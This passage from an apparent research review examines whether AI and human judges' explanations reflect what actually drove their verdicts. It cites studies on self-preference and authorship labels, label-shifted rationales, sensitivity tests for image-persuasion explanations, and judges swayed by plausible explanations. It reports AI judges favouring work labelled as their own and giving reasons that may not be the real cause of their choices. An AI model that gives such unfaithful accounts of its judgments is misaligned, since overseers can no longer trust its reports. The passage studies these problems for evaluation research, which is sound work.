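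The researchers told the judge whether a selection was its own or another model's, but half of these labels were false. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its scores on every quality by 0.29 to 0.57 points. The selection's actual source had almost no effect.

### People and models judging the same passages

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 models to choose which of two versions of a story better fitted a given style. The story comes from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote it in 30 of these styles, and the judges compared its versions with Queneau's. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

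| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The last two rows differ by 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models, so the labels influenced both, and the models more. Queneau's fame alone doesn't explain the effect on models, which was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

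Haverals and Martin also found that judges reversed their criteria, so that the same feature of a passage could count in its favour under one label and against it under the other. By Beardsley and Sibley's standard of consistency, something else must explain the reversal, and because the passage was the same, that must be the label. An explanation that cites only the feature ("the slang feels forced") can't account for both reactions.

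### Different explanations for the same verdict

Labels can also change an explanation without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was better. The labels credited each summary to a language model or to an older method that extracts sentences, or gave it an official-looking but meaningless badge.

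The models largely rewrote their explanations after seeing a label, even when the verdict stayed the same. The paper reports an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By its formula, a change that large would mean the two explanations were closer to opposite in meaning than to unrelated. This is hard to believe of two comments on the same summaries, so the number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

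A more informative measure is how often an explanation's wording leaned towards the label. This happened in about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's, and at most about 10% of those from the other three models.

If a judge gives two different explanations for the same verdict, at least one explanation may be false. Both could be true, though, if a label gave the judge a second reason for a verdict it would have reached anyway.

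Tapwal and colleagues also tried to make the judges more reliable. In their method, the model writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. It then scores the summaries using only those notes and adds up the scores. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges using this method changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for judges who simply gave a verdict.

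Fixing the notes in advance seems to contribute to this stability, although much of it could also have come from ties. Without labels, the new method called 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs equal. A simpler method, which listed the four criteria without fixing the notes first, also produced many ties (71% to 84%), but its judges still changed their verdicts 76% to 82% of the time. Like a concept bottleneck, however, the new method replaces the holistic judgment instead of explaining it.

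The paper treats stability under irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. An explanation can be faithful without being stable, however. A judge who preferred a summary because of its label, and said so, would fail the stability test despite telling the truth. Another judge could pass by ignoring the labels and giving the same false explanation every time.

### Explaining why an image persuades

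For images, it's easy to confuse a correct explanation with a faithful one. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered professional designs by moving, recolouring or otherwise changing some of their elements. They asked models whether each design had a particular flaw, such as poor hierarchy, and where it was. Models that reason before answering had no clear advantage over those that don't.

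The researchers knew which element they had altered, so they could check whether a model found the right region. But a model could correctly identify the heading as spoiling the layout even if the colours caused its unfavourable judgment of the design. To test this, we would have to restore the heading and see whether the judgment became more favourable.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, built this kind of check into a test of explanations. The models had to decide whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Lee and colleagues point out that such a judgment has no fixed sequence of reasoning steps and may have several valid explanations, so they had no single correct explanation to compare the models' explanations with.

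The images came from a collection in which four people had rated each one. The researchers kept only the roughly 1,000 on which the raters largely agreed, and scored each explanation on three measures:

- **Groundedness:** Are its claims about the image true? GPT-6 Astra judged this.
- **Consistency:** Does the explanation support the verdict? GPT-5 judged this.
- **Sensitivity:** Does the model become less confident in its verdict when the evidence cited in the explanation is weaker? GPT-5 wrote an instruction for weakening that evidence, an image editor carried it out, and the model judged the new image.

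The formula for sensitivity is:

change = log P(verdict, original image) − log P(verdict, edited image)

An explanation passes on sensitivity if the change in the model's confidence is above 0. Suppose a model says a kitchen scene is persuasive because it contains a coffee machine, but it was responding to the warm light. The explanation is grounded, because the machine is there, and consistent, because a coffee machine is at least some reason to say yes. But removing only the machine should leave the model's confidence about the same, so the explanation would probably fail on sensitivity.

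Lee and colleagues compared untrained models with models they had trained in two ways. One method rewarded correct verdicts. The other trained models to imitate explanations written by larger models that had been given the right verdict. The results are averages over four small models. "Balanced accuracy" is the average of the accuracy on persuasive images and the accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing gives 50%.

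| | Balanced accuracy | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Imitating explanations | 74.5% | 79.3% |

Imitation also gave the best consistency, about 9 points higher than no training. But the untrained models, which were the worst at judging persuasiveness, had the highest sensitivity. A model can therefore get better at the task while the evidence in its explanations matters less to its verdicts.

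Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' explanations listed many details, some of them minor, and that the smaller models learned to cite such details whether or not the details had influenced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about imitated explanations applies here.

Of the three measures, only sensitivity tests what produced the verdict. An explanation written by someone who had only seen the image and been told the verdict could score perfectly on the other two. But sensitivity also has weaknesses. It counts any fall in confidence, however small, although the researchers found that tiny changes had little effect on the scores. Three people judged that about 75% of the edits had worked as intended, and an edit may change other parts of the image too. The measure also can't detect omissions, so a model that responded to both the light and the machine could pass by mentioning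 only the machine. The paper acknowledges that its measures can't establish that a verdict depended on the stated reasons.

Letting one model grade another's explanation is also risky. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often on average when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers had such an explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became *more* likely to reject wrong answers when a plausible explanation was added.

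Lee and colleagues' groundedness judge seems to have been too strict more often than too lenient. On 300 further explanations, people agreed with 96% of its acceptances, and most disagreements were about explanations it had rejected.

### What people say they want from AI answers

Human raters also give reasons that are hard to match with their verdicts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first said how important seven qualities were to them in an AI's answers, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then asked their own questions, saw up to four models' answers to each opening question, and rated every answer from 1 to 100.

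If people know what they value, someone who puts factuality first should reward factual answers more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of measure for each quality. The first was a feature of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words for factuality, or the number of cautious phrases for safety. The second combined 12 text features to best predict how people perceived the quality. The third was other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the answer.

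The table shows how many more rating points people gave for a typical increase in a quality when their priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure of the quality | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Matching text feature | 0.00 |
| Combination of 12 text features | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinion of the model | 0.85 |

People's stated priorities matched the ratings when the measure was other people's perceptions of the answers. The text features alone would have suggested that people don't know what they value, but most of those features were poor measures. For instance, figures and capitalized words had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer.

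The match was also specific to each quality, and it disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired priorities with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity. The match is still a rough measure, because it gives all of a model's answers the same score and because people who found a model strong on one quality usually found it strong on the others too.

Length, which the survey never mentioned, had a much larger effect. Answers one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points on average. How much people rewarded length was only weakly related to their general priorities, but more closely related to their complaints. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

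After each conversation, participants also rated how well their favourite answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had mattered to their choice. The two ratings were strongly associated (0.55, where 1 is a perfect match), while the association between participants' stated reasons and the matching text features was only 0.03. The 0.55 may overstate people's self-knowledge, because they gave both ratings at the same time, after choosing, and in similar words. Someone who has just rated an answer as helpful may naturally say that helpfulness mattered to their choice.

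### "It was more helpful"

A participant's explanation, "I chose this answer because it was more helpful," can be true and still leave most of the judgment unexplained, because we don't know what made the answer seem helpful. In terms of Brunswik's lens model, it explains how a perceived quality led to the rating, but not how the text led to the perceived quality. Beardsley's use of "unified" to explain a judgment had the same problem.

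Trying to predict a rater's next verdict shows how much such an explanation leaves out. Anyone can make a prediction from "I prefer shorter answers" by counting words, but "I prefer helpful answers" is useful only to an observer who can already tell which answers the rater will find helpful. People often can, because they share many reactions, so an explanation like the second may work well between people but badly between a person and a machine that judges helpfulness differently.

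More concrete explanations aren't always better. In Chen and colleagues' study, 12 text features, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of answers to the same question. "It had 200 words and two headings" may be a true partial explanation, but it leaves out whether the answer was correct. Length may also have mattered partly because longer answers contained more information, in which case "it was more informative" would be the better explanation.

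The problem of level makes the experiments with labels harder to interpret. When GPT-4o chose the answer dated 2025 and called it clearer, it may have invented that reason to justify its choice. Or the date may have made the answer seem clearer, and GPT-4o may have chosen it for that reason. The explanation would then be true but incomplete, because it would leave out the date's original influence. Similarly, the students who disliked a cold teacher then found his accent irritating.

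The study by Chae and colleagues gives some support to this second possibility, because labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its coherence and originality scores as well as its average score. If one of those judges explained a high score by saying "it is more coherent", the explanation would match the coherence score it gave, even though the label had helped raise both scores.

To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could ask a judge to rate the clarity of each answer under both sets of dates, without choosing between the answers. If the dates changed its choices but not its clarity ratings, clarity could not explain the effect. If the dates also changed the ratings, a more complete explanation would be "This one seemed clearer, partly because I thought it was recent." But this result would not prove that clarity led to the choice, because the date could have affected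 the ratings and the choice separately.

### Comparing moral reasons

Another approach is to compare a model's reasons with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short moral cases. For some kinds of case, the judges also chose reasons from a fixed list of principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The best models gave the same verdict as most of the people in about 89% of cases.

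People and models agreed much less about reasons. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge cites harm and respect and another cites harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3. The overlap between people and models averaged 0.35 for everyday wrongs and 0.24 for cases about duties and excuses.

The overlap between one person and another was also low, at 0.42 and 0.27, so most of the disagreement about reasons was no greater than the ordinary disagreement among people. The leading models agreed with each other much more, at 0.69 and 0.48.

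People and models also consistently preferred different reasons. In one case, somebody says they needn't pay at a toll booth "because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models in the comparison called it morally wrong. In cases about duties, people cited keeping promises more than any other principle, and the models cited it much less often.

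None of this shows whether a reason was faithful, and Machidon and colleagues say they don't treat stated reasons as evidence of what caused a verdict. A model may be describing its own judgment accurately when it gives unusual reasons, or only imitating people when it gives typical human ones. The people's reasons may not be faithful either.

The toll-booth excuse is irrelevant and admits a theft, and either fact might be enough to reject it. To test the models' explanation, we could replace this excuse with one that is irrelevant but innocent, such as "because this car is blue." If a model still rejected the excuse, the theft would not have been necessary for its verdict. We could then try an excuse that is relevant but involves wrongdoing, to see whether wrongdoing is enough by itself.

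Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked at the style of moral reasoning instead. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through obeying rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas from 13 models, and had other models assign each response a stage. Those models placed 86% of the responses in stages 5 and 6, where the researchers estimate that only about 20% of human reasoning belongs. The stage hardly varied with the dilemma or with how the researchers asked.

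Kasat and colleagues interpret their results as "moral ventriloquism", in which models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning that way. They may be right, but a model's lofty language could also accurately explain its verdict. A model that gave great weight to human dignity would talk about dignity in every dilemma. The scoring models may also have favoured such language, since developers train many models to use it. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and the need for evidence from inside the network.

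Their most relevant finding for faithfulness is that some models justified their choices with stage 5 or 6 principles but chose actions that seemed to fit stage 3 or 4. A choice that contradicts its justification would suggest that the justification is unfaithful. But Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, whatever they decided to do, so it is unclear how an action can belong to a stage. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife, and someone could defend either choice with high-stage reasons.

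Researchers could test whether stated reasons are faithful by comparing them with weights fitted to the decisions. Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated such weights in *Whose Alignment?* for models and for the institutions that originally decided the same cases. Using 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, they fitted weights for 45 features to the decisions of the court and of each of ten models. The match between a model's weights and the court's ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini to −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano, where 1 means the same relative weights.

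They also found that two judges can be about equally accurate while deciding very differently. On old loan applications from a German bank, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the bank 52.5% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 48.3%. But DeepSeek approved 5.5% of applicants, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%.

This study compared one set of fitted weights with another and did not test explanations. Researchers could test them by also asking each model to report its weights. They could do the same with moral cases that vary features such as promises and harm. If a model rarely cites promises, its fitted weights might show that it gives them little weight, in which case it differs from people but describes itself correctly. They might instead show that it gives promises as much weight as people do, even though it rarely mentions them.
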